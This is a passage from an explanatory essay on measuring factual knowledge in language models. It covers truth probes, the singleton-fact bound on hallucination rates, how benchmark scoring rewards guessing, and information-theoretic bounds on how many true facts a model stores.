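If g and n are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones, and if n is longer, it gets them backwards. Training on both kinds of statement isolates g. A probe built this way also worked on topics it hadn't been trained on.

This answers the objection about negation for simple statements, but the direction may not be useful for every task. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset often did poorly on others that required different skills. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe may detect the model's uncertainty, because a model can identify a wrong answer without having stored the right one. Ranking several answers to the same question is less prone to this problem than judging single statements.

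At best, a truth direction in a model's activations shows what the training text supports, so a probe can't recover a fact the model had no way to learn from that text. If a museum opened in 1923 but every training text gives the year as 1925, and nothing else in the text bears on the date, the activations can't show that 1923 is right.

### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts appear so rarely in the training text that a model has little chance to learn them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses this to derive a minimum error rate for models after their initial training. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The result implies that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

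The facts that appear once needn't be the ones the model gets wrong. Their number indicates how many other facts the text leaves out. If person i accounts for a share q_i of birthday statements, the probability that this person appears exactly once in N random statements is N q_i (1 − q_i)^(N−1). Adding this up over all people and dividing by N gives the expected share of statements about people who appear once:

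Σ_i q_i (1 − q_i)^(N−1)

The same expression is the probability that a new statement concerns somebody who didn't appear in N − 1 earlier ones. With a million statements, the difference between N and N − 1 doesn't matter. So if 20 per cent of the statements concern people who appear once, about 200 of 1,000 new questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. Even if the model has learned every birthday in its training text, it will have to guess these 200. With 365 equally likely dates, it will get about 0.5 right and 199.5 wrong.

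The argument assumes that birthdays follow no pattern and that each question comes up as often as the corresponding statement appears in the text. It also assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. If the text nearly always gives a date, a calibrated model will too. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated in this sense. The exact bound is slightly lower than 20 per cent because it allows for lucky guesses, chance variation and imperfect calibration.

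Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of questions, which suggests that companies can reduce errors by training models to decline. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors aren't inevitable, and they blame benchmarks for rewarding guesses. If a test counts only right answers, guessing never lowers the score. Under Artificial Analysis's net score, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

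Other facts fit the assumptions less well than birthdays do. A researcher's name and university may suggest their field of study, and people don't ask about topics in proportion to how often web pages mention them. It is also unclear whether a fact counts as appearing once if 50 websites copy the same page.

A more serious limitation is that the theory covers only errors about facts the model couldn't have learned. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors on their Wikipedia facts to failures of recall. The exact share depends on their definitions, but if it is roughly right, missing facts account for a minority of the errors on that test. Missing facts may account for a much larger share of errors on obscure subjects.

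### Bounds on the amount of true information

No one has measured the total true information in a frontier model. Measuring it would require three things that nobody has for a large model: a list of everything the model has stored, a way to judge whether each item is true, and a rule for counting facts that follow from one another.

The number of parameters limits how much a model can retain. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can't hold more than 16 trillion bits, and the capacity experiments suggest 2 to 4 trillion. These figures include grammar, skills, memorised wording and falsehoods, so the true facts must take up less. The upper bound is uncertain for most commercial models, because the companies keep the number of parameters secret.

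Right answers give a lower bound. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 plausible years. If a model gets a share e of such questions wrong, a standard result called Fano's inequality guarantees that its answers contain at least

log2 500 − H(e) − e × log2 499

bits per question about the true years, where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e). The two subtracted terms allow for not knowing which answers are wrong and what should replace them. With 30 per cent wrong, this comes to 8.97 − 0.88 − 2.69, or 5.4 bits. The calculation treats all 500 years as equally likely and independent of one another, and it would give less if they weren't.

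Suppose a model correctly answers 70 per cent of 1,000 questions drawn at random from a list of 10 million such facts. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so the model can probably state around 7 million of the facts, and its answers would contain at least about 54 million bits of true information. Current benchmarks don't support this extrapolation, because their designers choose questions for difficulty instead of drawing them at random. Even with a random sample, the lower bound would be about 37,000 times smaller than the 2 trillion bits that a trillion parameters might hold.
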